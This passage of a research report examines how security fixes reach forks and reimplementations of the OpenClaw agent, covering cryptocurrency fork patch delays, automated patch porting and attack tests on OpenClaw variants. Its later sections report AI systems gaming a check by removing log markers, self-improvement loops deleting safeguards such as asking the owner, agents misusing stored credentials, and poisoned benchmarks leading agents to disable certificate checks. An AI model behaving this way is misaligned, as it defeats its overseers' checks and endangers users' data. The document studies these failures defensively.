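Zhu and colleagues also report that the median fork "exposes" only 7.19 per cent of its commits, meaning that its developers offer that share to the original project (upstream) in *pull requests*, which are proposals to accept a change. Much of the rest is customisation that upstream may not want. The figure covers changes going from the fork to upstream, so it does not provide the missing upper limit on the share of upstream's fixes that forks take.

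The low figure does matter when a fork's developers are the first to fix a flaw. Zhu and colleagues examined 153 cases in which a fork had a security-related change that a related repository seemed to lack. They confirmed 83 as potential one-day vulnerabilities, including unpatched known flaws and weak build settings. The researchers selected cases where a change already appeared to be missing, so the result is not a rate for forks in general. A fix written for one OpenClaw fork could similarly fail to reach OpenClaw itself, and then even a fork that merges every upstream change would not get it.

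### Forks of Bitcoin and Ethereum

Cryptocurrencies provide the most detailed evidence on hard forks. Dogecoin, Litecoin and many others began as copies of Bitcoin's code, and each has its own developers and users. Billions of dollars are at stake, so their developers have a strong reason to patch.

Rebasing makes delays hard to measure, because each rebase overwrites the dates on which a fork's developers applied earlier patches. Andreina, Marson and colleagues built GitWatch to recover those dates from public logs of GitHub activity (*Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks*, 2022). They tracked 47 Bitcoin patches, spanning about a decade, across five forks. For each fork, the table leaves out patches that Bitcoin's developers made before the fork existed.

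| Fork | Average delay | Patches found |
|---|---|---|
| Litecoin | 115 days | 41 of 42 |
| Dogecoin | 185 days | 23 of 28 |
| Dash | 188 days | 21 of 28 |
| Monacoin | 503 days | 26 of 28 |
| DigiByte | 520 days | 25 of 28 |

Together, the forks had 136 of 154 applicable patches, or 88 per cent. The true share may be higher, since GitWatch can miss a patch that a fork's developers wrote themselves. The main problem for these five forks was how slowly they added patches.

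Users may have waited longer than the table suggests, because GitWatch makes three estimates and reports the earliest. For one change to Bitcoin's rules, its earliest estimate for Dogecoin was 147 days, but the change only appeared in a Dogecoin release after 958 days.

DigiByte and Monacoin seem to have received patches in batches. Their delays shrink steadily from older patches to newer ones and then jump up again, as you would expect if the developers occasionally rebased onto a newer version of Bitcoin. If that is the case, the delay for a fix depends mostly on how soon the next rebase happens, and much less on how dangerous the flaw is.

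Even a serious flaw could go unpatched in a fork for a long time. CVE-2017-18350 allowed a malicious proxy server to run code on a user's computer. Bitcoin's developers patched it within two days of its discovery in September 2017 but kept the details private until June 2019 to give users time to update. Four of the forks had the patch within 151 days. Dash's developers applied it in November 2019, five months after the details became public.

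*BlockScope* (Yi, Fang and colleagues, 2022) looked for missing fixes in a fork's code without relying on its history. The tool takes the lines around a patch, searches the fork for similar lines, and checks whether the code there looks more like the version before or after the patch. It can therefore recognise a fix even if someone renamed variables or copied the change by hand.

The researchers tested 38 patches on 16 forks of Bitcoin and Ethereum. Their tool found 101 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 13 of the forks, and the researchers found nine more by hand. In another 138 cases, the fork already had the fix. Excluding patches that didn't apply, the forks had 56 per cent of the fixes they needed (138 of 248), with 53 per cent for Bitcoin forks and 76 per cent for Ethereum forks.

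This is probably the best available estimate of *n* × *f*, the share of forks whose maintainers notice a fix and get it into their code. It comes from only 16 projects, and at least one of them, Avalanche, had some of the fixes from the start because its developers copied Ethereum's code after those fixes were made.

Of the 110 missing fixes, 41 were for flaws that a fork had inherited when it split from the original project, and 25 were for flaws that arrived later, when the fork's developers took a faulty commit from upstream. The remaining 44 were for flaws that arose from combinations of several commits. A fork that takes new features from upstream but misses the fixes can end up with flaws it would otherwise never have had. Dogecoin's developers, for example, took the Bitcoin commit that caused CVE-2021-3401 and then missed the fix.

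Patches were also slow to reach users. Yi and colleagues measured the time from a patch's commit in the original project to its release in the fork. Bitcoin forks mostly took over 200 days, while Ethereum forks released half of their patches within about 100 days. Part of this difference comes from the original projects, since Bitcoin's developers took up to 300 days to release a committed patch and Ethereum's took at most 22.

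Delays in taking fixes can be misleading on their own. DigiByte was the only Bitcoin fork in Yi and colleagues' comparison that kept up with Bitcoin's release schedule, yet it lacked 11 of the 25 fixes it needed, and its developers did not respond to the reports. Dogecoin had one fix and lacked 16, which left too few delays to include it in the comparison.

The age of the patches may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about DigiByte. DigiByte has the longest average delay in GitWatch's results, but GitWatch covered many older patches, and DigiByte's delays were much shorter for recent ones. Yi and colleagues tested Bitcoin patches from 2017 to 2020.

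Some of the other developers fixed many of the flaws after Yi and colleagues reported them. Dogecoin's developers fixed 11 of their 16, and Bitcoin Gold's fixed seven of 11 in a release about four months after the report. These developers were evidently able to port many of the missing fixes, and may not have noticed them before or thought them urgent. Yi and colleagues found that developers were more likely to act on a flaw with a CVE number. The maintainers who replied to Lefeuvre and colleagues more often lacked the people to make the repair, perhaps because fewer of them had a valuable currency to protect.

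### Which results apply to agent forks

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from what they measure, and their methods could give three different but correct results for the same fork. Suppose the original project publishes ten fixes in a year, and a fork's maintainers merge the first six after three days each, then stop merging. Zhu and colleagues' method would give a median delay of three days. Lefeuvre and colleagues would count the fork among the 77.7 per cent with an unpatched version, while Yi and colleagues would record six fixes and four vulnerabilities.

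The forks also differ in how closely they follow upstream. Zhu and colleagues' results apply best to actively developed tracking forks. ClawMongo would be an example if its maintainers regularly merge OpenClaw's changes. Such a fork could get most fixes within days or weeks, as long as the merging continues. Lightly edited private copies might do at least as well, but Zhu and colleagues excluded them.

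The cryptocurrency studies are a better guide for a hard fork of OpenClaw with its own developers and users. They suggest that fixes would arrive months or years late, and that the fork would have perhaps half to three-quarters of the fixes it needs at any given time. An agent fork without a large company or a valuable currency behind it could easily do worse.

Most of OpenClaw's GitHub forks probably resemble the millions in Lefeuvre and colleagues' first count, many of them unused or forgotten. NanoClaw's forks are harder to classify. They are tracking forks if their owners run the update command regularly. Otherwise, each customised copy gradually becomes a hard fork whose only maintainer may be unable to read the code.

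None of these methods works from outside on a fork whose code is private. *ASTELD* lists four closed-source commercial adaptations of OpenClaw, including Tencent's ClawPro. The nearest evidence concerns Cursor and Windsurf, two closed-source AI coding tools forked from Microsoft's VS Code editor. In October 2025, the security company OX Security reported that both still contained a March version of the Chromium browser engine, and that at least 94 known vulnerabilities had been published since. OX Security built a working attack for only one of them, so it is unclear how many of the others were exploitable in these editors. Still, the report shows that commercial forks can fall months behind, even when they have 1.8 million users by OX Security's count. OX Security's *the curse of the fork when patching is not trivial* advises users to install patches as soon as they are available, but users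 can't do that until the fork's maker releases one.

Reimplementations such as IronClaw and PicoClaw fall outside all of this evidence, since they don't contain OpenClaw's code.

At OpenClaw's pace, even a 100-day delay, roughly the median for the Ethereum forks, is serious. A fork that far behind on 15 May would have been running code from early February and could have lacked the fixes for most of the 602 advisories. A single merge could have brought in the fixes it needed, if they were still compatible with the fork's code.

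## Whether a fix still works after the code has diverged

Git can merge a fix cleanly only where the fork's lines are still much the same as the original's. Conflicts become more likely as the fork's developers change more of the code around the flaw, and a reimplementation has no matching lines at all. But these changes sometimes remove the flaw too, so a program that has diverged may not be vulnerable.

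### One fix in four kinds of copy

Software engineers call similar pieces of code *clones* and commonly sort them into four types. Type 1 clones are identical except for spacing and comments. Type 2 clones also differ in names or fixed values. Type 3 clones also have whole statements added, removed or changed. Type 4 clones do the same job with different code.

A missing permission check shows what this means for a fix. Suppose an agent runs any command that arrives in a chat message, whoever sent it. The fix adds one line, marked with a plus sign, so that only the owner's commands run:

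```
  function runCommand(sender, command) {
+     if (!isOwner(sender)) return refuse();
      log(command);
      return shell.run(command);
  }
```

In a **Type 1** case, the fork's developers have never touched this function. Git finds the unchanged lines around the edit, even if they have moved further down the file, and inserts the check. A reworded comment beside the edit can make Git reject the patch, but a person can resolve that in seconds.

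In the **Type 2** case, the fork uses `user` and `cmd` instead of `sender` and `command`. Git can no longer match the lines, so it can't apply the fix automatically. A tool that searches for similar text can still find the place to change, and one that compares code structure can adapt the fix to use `isOwner(user)`. Both fail if the fork's developers have also renamed `isOwner`, because that name doesn't appear in the old function and the tools have nothing to compare it with.

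**Type 3.** The fork's agent collects messages from a group chat and runs them together:

```
  function runBatch(messages) {
      for (const m of messages) {
          log(m.text);
          shell.run(m.text);
      }
  }
```

Text matching is unreliable here because few of the lines are alike. Semantic matching, which traces how data moves through a program, can show that both functions pass chat text to the shell. But the check now has to go inside the loop, and it should skip one message instead of ending the function. A tool that put the check at the top of the function and tested only the first sender would produce a patch that runs without errors but leaves the flaw in place.

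**Type 4.** In a Rust program with the same flaw, one component queues commands and another runs them, but the queue doesn't record who sent each command. A tool might recognise that the two programs behave alike, but it couldn't fix the Rust program by inserting a line. The developers have to store the sender with every command, pass it through the queue and then check it. If both programs already send commands through a shared, stable interface, one check there would cover them both.

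A patch wrongly adapted to diverged code can be worse than no patch. *PortGPT* (2025), which presents an AI agent for *backporting* (porting a fix to an older version of the same program), gives an example in which the fix copies at most 63 characters into a block of memory. If the older version differs only in the names it uses, Git can't apply the fix, but FixMorph, a tool that compares code structure, patches it correctly. In another version the block holds only 32 bytes, so FixMorph's patch would let the program write past the end of it, the kind of error the fix should prevent. TSBPort, a tool with templates for common kinds of fix, can adjust the size, but not if the program requests the memory while it is running. A language model given a simple prompt produced a correct patch for that case.

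### When divergence removes the flaw

A fork's developers can remove a flaw without knowing it existed. If they delete the shell tool, for example, nobody can send it commands.

Lefeuvre and colleagues allowed for this by dropping the 43 per cent of their severe cases in which the fork no longer had every file that the fix changed. This is a sensible first filter, but a fork that lacks one of those files may still have the flaw, because the missing file might be a minor part of the fix or the faulty code might have moved elsewhere.

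An older version of a program can need a fix even if it lacks the function that the fix edits. Part of the fix for CVE-2022-32250, a Linux vulnerability, edits a function that doesn't exist in version 5.4. The same code was in a different function in another file, and it still needed the fix, but a search for the missing function would suggest that there was nothing to repair. *PortGPT* describes how a developer can use the Git history to find the code.

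Reach covers only affected copies, so forks that have lost the flaw should not count towards it. Suppose 100 forks inherit a flaw, 40 later drop the faulty feature, and 30 of the other 60 get a working fix. Reach is 50 per cent. A scan for the patch would find it missing from 70 forks, although only 30 are still vulnerable.

The kind of flaw also matters. A rewrite in Rust removes many memory errors, because the compiler rejects most of the code that causes them. The compiler does not catch a missing permission check, so a developer who copies the original design faithfully will probably copy the omission too.

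### The same flaw in separately written programs

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, surveyed 688 open-source projects for training models, running them and building agents. They also collected 251 published vulnerabilities from 18 projects and found the same mistakes in several projects. Eleven of the vulnerabilities, in seven projects, let an attacker choose a web address for the program to fetch. Another 13, in four projects, let an attacker bypass access controls.

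Their main example involves two programs for fine-tuning models. LLaMA-Factory let a user specify the path to an *adapter* (a small add-on to a model's parameters), and it loaded the file in a way that could run code hidden inside. ms-swift does a similar job with different code. It puts the user's path into a command and runs that command as a separate process, which loads the file just as unsafely. A tool that followed function calls from the web page to the loading step would be unable to trace them past the command.

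INFRASCOPE, the researchers' own tool, uses language models to search for such cases. It first summarises how a known flaw works and what each part of the target program does, then inspects the parts that do a similar job to the faulty code. Finally, it checks each suspected flaw against the code and, where it can do so safely, tries an attack in an isolated environment.

Dong and colleagues tested INFRASCOPE with eight known flaws and 20 target projects. It reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real. Including a case study of OpenClaw, they found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and maintainers had acknowledged 11 of them by the time of the paper.

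These numbers don't show how common repeated flaws are, because the researchers chose areas where many projects resemble each other. INFRASCOPE also missed some flaws. Claude Code, a general coding agent, found slightly more real flaws than INFRASCOPE did from the same starting points, though it used over seven times as much text. Searches like this could help maintainers of reimplementations notice flaws they would never find by tracing commits, but attackers can run the same searches.

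Of the projects in the survey that started in February 2026, 53 were for building or running agents. Dong and colleagues judged 36 of these to be similar to OpenClaw and another nine partly similar. Projects with similar designs are more likely to share a flaw, though the similarity doesn't prove that they do.

Many of these projects may also have no active maintainer to warn. The survey includes 428 repositories last updated in March 2026, only six of them OpenClaw-like. If the researchers collected their data at the end of that month, most of the 36 OpenClaw-like projects had stopped receiving updates within weeks of starting.

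### Security tests within the OpenClaw family

Even programs that share OpenClaw's code can respond differently to the same attack. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 tests on OpenClaw and five commercial products built on it. All six had serious weaknesses, but the weaknesses differed. Tencent's QClaw leaked credentials in 86 per cent of the relevant tests, while attempts to gain higher privileges on Zhipu's AutoClaw succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

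OpenClaw and Moonshot AI's KimiClaw offer the most useful comparison because both ran the same model, Kimi K2.5. Attempts to spread to other machines on the network succeeded in 8 per cent of tests on OpenClaw and 67 per cent on KimiClaw. Those percentages are consistent with one success in 12 tests and eight in 12, so the sample is probably small. But the gap is wide, and differences in the two products' code or settings are the most likely explanation. A fix tested only on OpenClaw might therefore protect KimiClaw's users less well, even if the patch applies without a conflict.

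Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, varied both the platform and the model. They ran 406 attack tasks on OpenClaw, on Nvidia's NemoClaw and on SeClaw, a slimmed-down OpenClaw derivative with extra defences. Each task used marked credentials, so the researchers could check automatically whether any ended up in a reply, an outgoing message, the agent's memory or a log.

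With GPT-5.4 as the model, SeClaw cut the share of successful attacks from 70 to 22 per cent. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share was already near 22 per cent on every platform, so the same defences barely lowered it.

Some of SeClaw's improvement came from having fewer features. Malicious plugins, which run inside the agent's own process, succeeded in every test on the unhardened platforms, regardless of the model used. SeClaw can't load plugins bundled with a skill, so it doesn't have this flaw, and a patch for OpenClaw's plugin loader would have nothing to fix there.

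### Porting a fix automatically

An automatic tool has to do much the same work as a developer who ports a fix by hand:

1. Find the place: the tool splits the patch into blocks of changed lines and looks for the matching code for each one. PortGPT can look up names and read the Git history to see where code has moved.
2. Adapt the change: it rewrites each block to suit the target's names, types and structure.
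3. Compile: it applies all the blocks together and uses any error messages to correct them.
4. Test: it runs the project's tests and, if one is available, an attack that exploits the flaw.

Compiling a ported patch catches many renamed functions that simpler tools miss. For example, the text editor Vim has a function named `dict_find`, which its hard fork Neovim renamed `tv_dict_find`, so a Vim patch that uses the old name won't compile in Neovim. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting*, built a tool that takes the unknown name from the error message, finds places where the two programs do the same thing with different code, and gives those pairs to a language model as examples. The tool repaired more than twice as many faulty ports as the best alternative.

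Successful compilation is weak evidence of security, however. *Keeping Up with the Kernel* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer used one automatic rule to convert seven Linux drivers for LED lights to a newer interface. In four of them, the change let Linux use memory it had already freed. The mistake stayed in the code for more than four years.

The researchers also asked three language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to adapt Linux drivers to changed interfaces. When the old driver no longer compiled, about 80 per cent of the models' attempts compiled, and 33 to 41 per cent strictly matched the developers' own change. The match rate was only about 3 per cent when the old driver still compiled.

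This task is harder than porting a fix because the models had no patch to follow. Some good answers also fail the strict measure. Yang, Liu and colleagues read 103 of one model's attempts that compiled but differed in wording from the developers' version. They accepted 49 and found new defects in 27. The result is still worrying for fixes like the permission check, because an agent compiles without the check and no error message shows that it is missing.

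Pan, Hu and colleagues (2024) were the first to test a language model on hard forks, in *Automating Zero-Shot Patch Porting for Hard Forks*. Their tool, PPatHF, correctly ported 42 per cent of a set of Vim patches to Neovim. Neovim's developers had ported over 76 per cent of Vim's security patches by hand, but with a median delay of 37 days, so a faster method would clearly have been useful.

Two larger comparisons followed. *BackportBench* (Zhong, Huang and He, 2025) tested general coding agents on Python, Java and JavaScript packages. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised tools on C and C++ programs, and PortGPT did best. The table gives the best result for each set of cases.

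| Study | Task | Success | Standard for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, Hu and colleagues | Vim patches to Neovim | 42.3% of 310 | Same syntax as the developers' port |
| *PortGPT* | Linux fixes from earlier studies | 89.2% of 1,815 | Manual review |
| *PortGPT* | Harder fixes in 34 programs | 62.3% of 146 | Manual review |
| Zhong and colleagues | Fixes to other versions of the same package | 70.8% of 202 | The project's tests pass |
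| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Fixes to a different repository, such as a fork | 62.7% of 118 | Close match to the developers' port |
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | Fixes with a working attack and a test | 80.0% of 45 | Attack fails and test passes |

The last row uses the most convincing standard, but its 45 cases are probably not typical. The researchers could include a fix only if they could build the program, run a test and reproduce the attack, and just two of the 45 involved a different repository.

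Success falls sharply as the code diverges, which is the most important result for agent forks. In Yang, Zhang and colleagues' main test, PortGPT correctly ported 85.2 per cent of patches that needed no change but only 24.0 per cent of those that had to be restructured. No tool correctly ported a patch of more than 500 lines.

The researchers examined 120 failed attempts at difficult ports. In 45 per cent, the patch was empty, malformed, in the wrong place or full of unrelated edits. In another 39 per cent, the tool had changed only some of the code that needed to change together. One fix had to pass a new setting through four functions in GrapheneOS, a phone operating system that uses a modified version of Linux. PortGPT made only two of the ten edits needed, and one of those had an error. The queue in the Rust example would need the same kind of repair.

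Zhong and colleagues found a much smaller drop. Their best agent solved 20 of 32 cases with logical or structural changes, and 72 of 104 where the patch needed no change. The programming language made more difference: the agent solved 91 per cent of the Python cases but only 10 of 23 in JavaScript, the closest of the three languages to OpenClaw's TypeScript. That is a small sample, and none of the cases involved a fork.

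Current models would probably do better on all of these tests. PortGPT ran on GPT-4o, from 2024, and the best agent in *BackportBench* used Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025. Nobody has published a comparable test on forks of OpenClaw.

Even a correctly ported fix can leave a fork vulnerable if the original fix was incomplete. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) studied 1,646 vulnerabilities that had more than one patch. Developers had needed separate patches for different branches or projects in 830 cases, and an earlier patch had been incomplete in 641. In one Linux file system, the first patch was meant to reject any count above a maximum, but the program could misread a very large count as a negative number and accept it. The second patch came 18 days later. A fork that received only the first patch would still have been vulnerable, though its maintainers would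 have had good reason to think it was safe.

Porting a fix to a reimplementation starts to resemble writing a new one, which is much harder than backporting. *SoK* (2026), a review of how developers find and repair flaws in operating systems, explains that backporting is manageable because the original patch already contains the solution. When language models had to write new fixes for 80 difficult Linux crashes, they repaired at most 6 per cent. Porting an OpenClaw patch to IronClaw would fall between these two tasks, because IronClaw's developers would know what went wrong but would have to work out the correct Rust code themselves.

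### Whether cheap rewriting helps more than it hurts

Language models make variants easier to repair and to create. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes using Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, into another programming language in 11 days. Sipeed built PicoClaw in a day.

Attempts at repair are cheap too. Yang, Zhang and colleagues put PortGPT's average cost at $0.38 and 2.2 minutes per fix. At that price, trying to port fixes for all 602 OpenClaw advisories published by 15 May to one fork would cost about $230. But if the tool succeeded only as often as it did across repositories, about 225 of the ports would be wrong, and finding them would cost far more than the porting.

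For now, easy rewriting probably speeds up divergence more than repair. A developer rewrites a program once and can tell from ordinary use whether the result works. Repairs have to continue for as long as people run the program, and a missing security check may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. Rewriting a program in another language also makes every later fix to the original among the hardest to carry over.

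Two practices could make fixes more likely to work in diverged forks. Upstream developers could publish an attack test with each patch, so that a coding agent could check whether its ported version works, although attackers could use the test too. Fork owners could also port their customisations to the new upstream version, which NanoClaw's tools already include a command for, instead of porting each fix to the old fork. This approach requires only one port per update, however many fixes the update contains, and keeps the fixes as upstream wrote them. It suits a fork with a few added features, but not a complete rewrite.

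### Fixes to instructions and refusal rules

Some fixes have no code to port. Suppose OpenClaw's developers respond to the permission flaw by adding "Run commands only for your owner" to the agent's instructions. A fork's maintainers can copy that sentence, but its effect depends on the model, the rest of the prompt and whether the harness tells the model who sent each message. In the Rust program with the queue, the model could have no way to follow the rule.

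Other rules depend on one part of a product. Wang and colleagues describe a filter in KimiClaw's web page that blocks messages containing certain sensitive file paths before they reach the agent. A fork whose users write to the agent through Telegram has no such page, so its developers would have to put the filter somewhere else and decide again what it should block.

The only way to know whether such a fix works in another design is to test the agent's behaviour. For the permission rule, a tester could send commands from a stranger's account and count how many the agent runs, with and without the new instruction. The tester should also send commands from the owner's account, because an agent that refuses everyone would pass the first test. Niu and colleagues' marked credentials suit this kind of test because they show whether a secret has leaked, regardless of how the agent's code works.

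A few refusals are weak evidence that a fix still works, because an agent may answer the same request differently each time. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each attempt, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 60 refusals in 60 tests, we can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent takes 300 refusals in 300 tests. Even at a 1 per cent failure rate, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

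Testers would also have to repeat the work for each model that owners use. The defences that protected GPT-5.4 well in SeClaw left Gemini 3.1 Pro more vulnerable to two of the four kinds of attack that Niu and colleagues tested.

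## Whether a self-modifying agent keeps a fix

An ordinary program keeps a correct fix until somebody changes the program. A self-modifying agent may change itself several times a day, and any of those changes can remove the fix or make it useless. Whether the fix lasts therefore depends on what the agent can edit and how it decides which edits to keep.

### Four ways to lose a fix

Suppose a copy of OpenClaw has received the permission check from the earlier example, so it runs only its owner's commands. The agent could leave the check out when it rewrites the function to make it faster. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a similar case, in which researchers set a self-improving system to reduce false claims of tool use, which they detected through special markers in the logs. One version removed the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, and scored highly without solving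 the problem.

Selection can also remove a fix. The check may block a few legitimate commands or take an extra step, so versions without it score slightly better. A system that keeps its best scorers will gradually fill up with those versions.

Old memories and skills can bring back the unsafe behaviour while the fix is still in place. If, before the fix, the agent built a skill that sends commands straight to the shell, it can keep using that skill afterwards. A scan for the patch would find the patch and wrongly count the copy as safe.

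Finally, a copy can go back to an older version, through an owner's backup or an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

A fix is easier to lose if the agent can edit the file that contains it. An agent that can edit only its memory and instructions can't delete a check in the harness code, although it may find a way round it. It can, however, delete a fix that consists of one sentence in an instruction file.

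### A simple model of persistence

If each edit removes the fix with probability *r*, the share of copies that still have it after *m* edits is

k = (1 − r)^m

Here *k* is persistence, the last factor in the formula for reach. With *r* = 0.02, 82 per cent of copies still have the fix after 10 edits, 36 per cent after 50 and 13 per cent after 100. The value of *r* is assumed, because nobody has measured it for agents in everyday use.

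Regular checks help a great deal. If a program outside each agent looks for the fix after every tenth edit and restores it where it is missing, the share of agents with the fix falls from 100 to 82 per cent between checks and averages about 91 per cent. Checking after every fifth edit raises the average to 96 per cent.

The model uses the same *r* for every copy, so it may overstate the long-run loss. If half the copies never lose the fix and the other half lose it with probability 0.04 per edit, the average *r* is still 0.02, but 56 per cent of copies still have the fix after 50 edits.

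*r* depends on the probability that an edit would remove the fix and the probability that the system accepts such an edit. Random mistakes affect the first probability, while selection raises the second if the fix lowers the agent's score, because an edit that removes the fix then improves the score and is more likely to be accepted.

### How often a test accepts the loss of a safeguard

*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) ran 411 improvement loops in which an agent's harness changed while its model stayed fixed. In one setup, the agent's notes contained another user's working password, and four written safeguards told the agent not to use it. Most loops proposed deleting one safeguard per generation. The system then compared the old and new versions on a batch of tasks, usually 40, to decide which to keep.

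When the safeguards barely lowered the score, a rule that accepted any higher score let through 48 per cent of the deletions. Most of these passed by chance, because scores vary from run to run. The same rule accepted 36 per cent of edits that changed nothing. A stricter rule requiring a statistically significant improvement let through only 4 per cent of the deletions.

The stricter rule failed when a safeguard made the agent worse at its tasks. In a second set-up, the agent had three steps to clear old entries from a simulated service, and one safeguard made it ask the owner first. The main model solved 30 per cent of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100 per cent without them. Deleting the safeguard about asking was a real improvement by the test's standard, and the stricter rule accepted that deletion in 15 of 20 proposals across three models.

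The table combines these measured rates with an assumption that 4 per cent of edits would delete the fix.

| Rule for accepting edits | Cost of the safeguard | Deletions accepted (measured) | Resulting *r* | Copies with the fix after 50 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | Almost none | 48% | 0.019 | 38% |
| Significant improvement | Almost none | 4% | 0.0016 | 92% |
| Significant improvement | High | 75% | 0.03 | 22% |

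Testing on more tasks can make a self-modifying agent more likely to drop a safeguard. When a safeguard lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points, loops with 20 tasks per batch kept all six harnesses protected, while loops with 40 tasks per batch lost protection in all six. With larger batches, a loop can detect smaller gains, including the gain from dropping a safeguard.

Tests for harm also missed the deletion of a safeguard when another safeguard prevented the same harm. In one loop, a harness lost three safeguards this way and still misused credentials in only 2.5 per cent of runs. When So and colleagues ran the same harness with a weaker model, the rate was 57.5 per cent. With two stronger models it was at or below 5 per cent, so the danger is mainly for owners who switch to a cheaper, weaker model.

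The researchers planted most of the deletions and say their results do not estimate how often deployed systems lose safeguards. Their three runs of GEPA, an existing optimiser that chooses its own edits, suggest that outright deletion may be uncommon. All three final harnesses kept the password rules word for word. But two had gained an instruction to log in with the stored credentials, and the weaker model misused those credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one harness and 5 of 40 with the other.

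### Safety decay without an attacker

An agent can also become less safe while it learns from ordinary work. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this "misevolution" and tested it in four parts of an agent:

- Model: they tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they invented. All became less safe. For a computer-use agent, *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) gives a rise in completed unsafe actions from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent.
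- Memory: a coding agent summarised its strategies over three rounds of programming tasks. With those summaries in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent.
- Tools: agents built a tool for a harmless task and then had a chance to reuse it where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5 per cent of the 25 cases ended unsafely.
- Workflow: a system rearranged the steps of a coding agent to improve its test scores. Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, partly because a new step chose the most detailed of several answers, which could also be the most harmful.

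Simple countermeasures helped but did not restore the original level of safety. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules brought its refusal rate back up to 66.9 per cent. Extra safety training raised the share of safe answers from one self-trained model from 59.5 per cent to only 62.75 per cent.

These experiments measured habits from the models' original training, not fixes delivered later. They are good evidence that a fix made through instructions or refusal rules could fade. They provide little evidence about a patch in the harness code, which a new memory can't delete.

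The decay also takes several forms rather than following the smooth curve of the simple model. In Shao and colleagues' self-trained models, safety declined gradually. A simulated customer service agent stayed stable for over 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to offer refunds too freely. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a third pattern, in which the success rate of attacks rose soon after the agents began storing experiences, all from harmless tasks, and never returned to its starting level. Since one stored experience can cause most of the decline in safety, checking soon after each change to memory is probably better than checking at fixed intervals.

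### The ratchet experiment

If memory can weaken a safe instruction, restoring the instruction may not be enough. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this in a small experiment. The agent's original description of itself called for careful answers that admit uncertainty, but an edited version called for decisive answers with few caveats. While the edited version was in force, the agent stored memories of users who asked for speed and confidence. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place.

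A second model scored how strongly the answers showed the decisive style, from 1 to 7. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the edited description and memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The *hysteresis ratio* is the share of the change that remained:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The ratio measures how much of the change survived when the description was restored, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In this case, about two-thirds survived.

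The result is very preliminary because it comes from five test questions and one family of models, with another model as the judge. The restored agent may just have been doing what its users wanted, since the stored messages explicitly asked for quick answers with few caveats. Tallam did not test an agent with the same memories that had never had the edited description, which would have shown how much of the 0.68 came from the requests alone.

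For someone repairing an agent, though, the remaining behaviour matters more than its cause. A maintainer who corrects an instruction file should also look for memories and skills that conflict with the correction. The experiment doesn't show whether deleting the memories would have brought the score back to 2.0.

### Poisoned benchmarks

A bad trait can also enter through the tests that an agent uses to improve itself. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave three self-modifying coding agents programming tasks that involved fetching web pages securely. A program normally checks a website's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right site. The test servers' certificates failed this check, so an agent could pass the tests only by turning the check off.

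The researchers then gave the evolved agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, on which the check would have worked. Hyperagents, a general self-improving system, turned the check off in all 30 solutions in both runs, but in none after evolving on a clean version of the tasks. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, also failed in all 30, and its built-in committee of three AI reviewers had approved the change. The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to infect. It succumbed to the attack only after the researchers rewrote part of its prompt, and then with only one of three models.

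The attempts to remove the trait are the most relevant to safety fixes. Roesner and Kohno let one infected agent of each kind evolve for about four to ten more generations on different tasks. The table shows how many of the 30 solutions were still vulnerable.

| Tasks used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version of the original tasks | 28 | 30 | 30 |
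| General security tasks, with one on certificates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tasks that penalised this exact flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA rewrote it to apply in fewer cases, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its faulty tool alongside a new, safe one.

The harmful instruction was no longer useful on the clean tasks, but it didn't lower the score either, and the agents left it in place. A safety fix that doesn't lower the score might last for the same reason. This fits with GEPA keeping its password rules, and it suggests that *r* could be well below 0.02 for such a fix and well above 0.02 for one that lowers the score.

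### Evidence from deployed agents

All measurements so far come from sandboxes or other controlled tests. There is much less evidence from deployed agents, and most of it concerns Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) notes that agents there can edit SOUL.md, the file that describes their character, if their owners allow it, and cites documented cases in which an agent's personality drifted or became hostile. These cases show that lasting self-modification happens outside the laboratory, but not how often, and none includes observations of an agent after a safety fix.

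Moltbook is also a poor place to observe what agents do by themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to separate autonomous agents from those that people were directing. None of the viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent. The religions and anti-human manifestos that made headlines probably came from people posting through their agents.

### Whether isolated populations must lose safety

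*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a society of agents can't have continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and stable safety together. If this applied to OpenClaw's descendants, every fix would eventually wear off.

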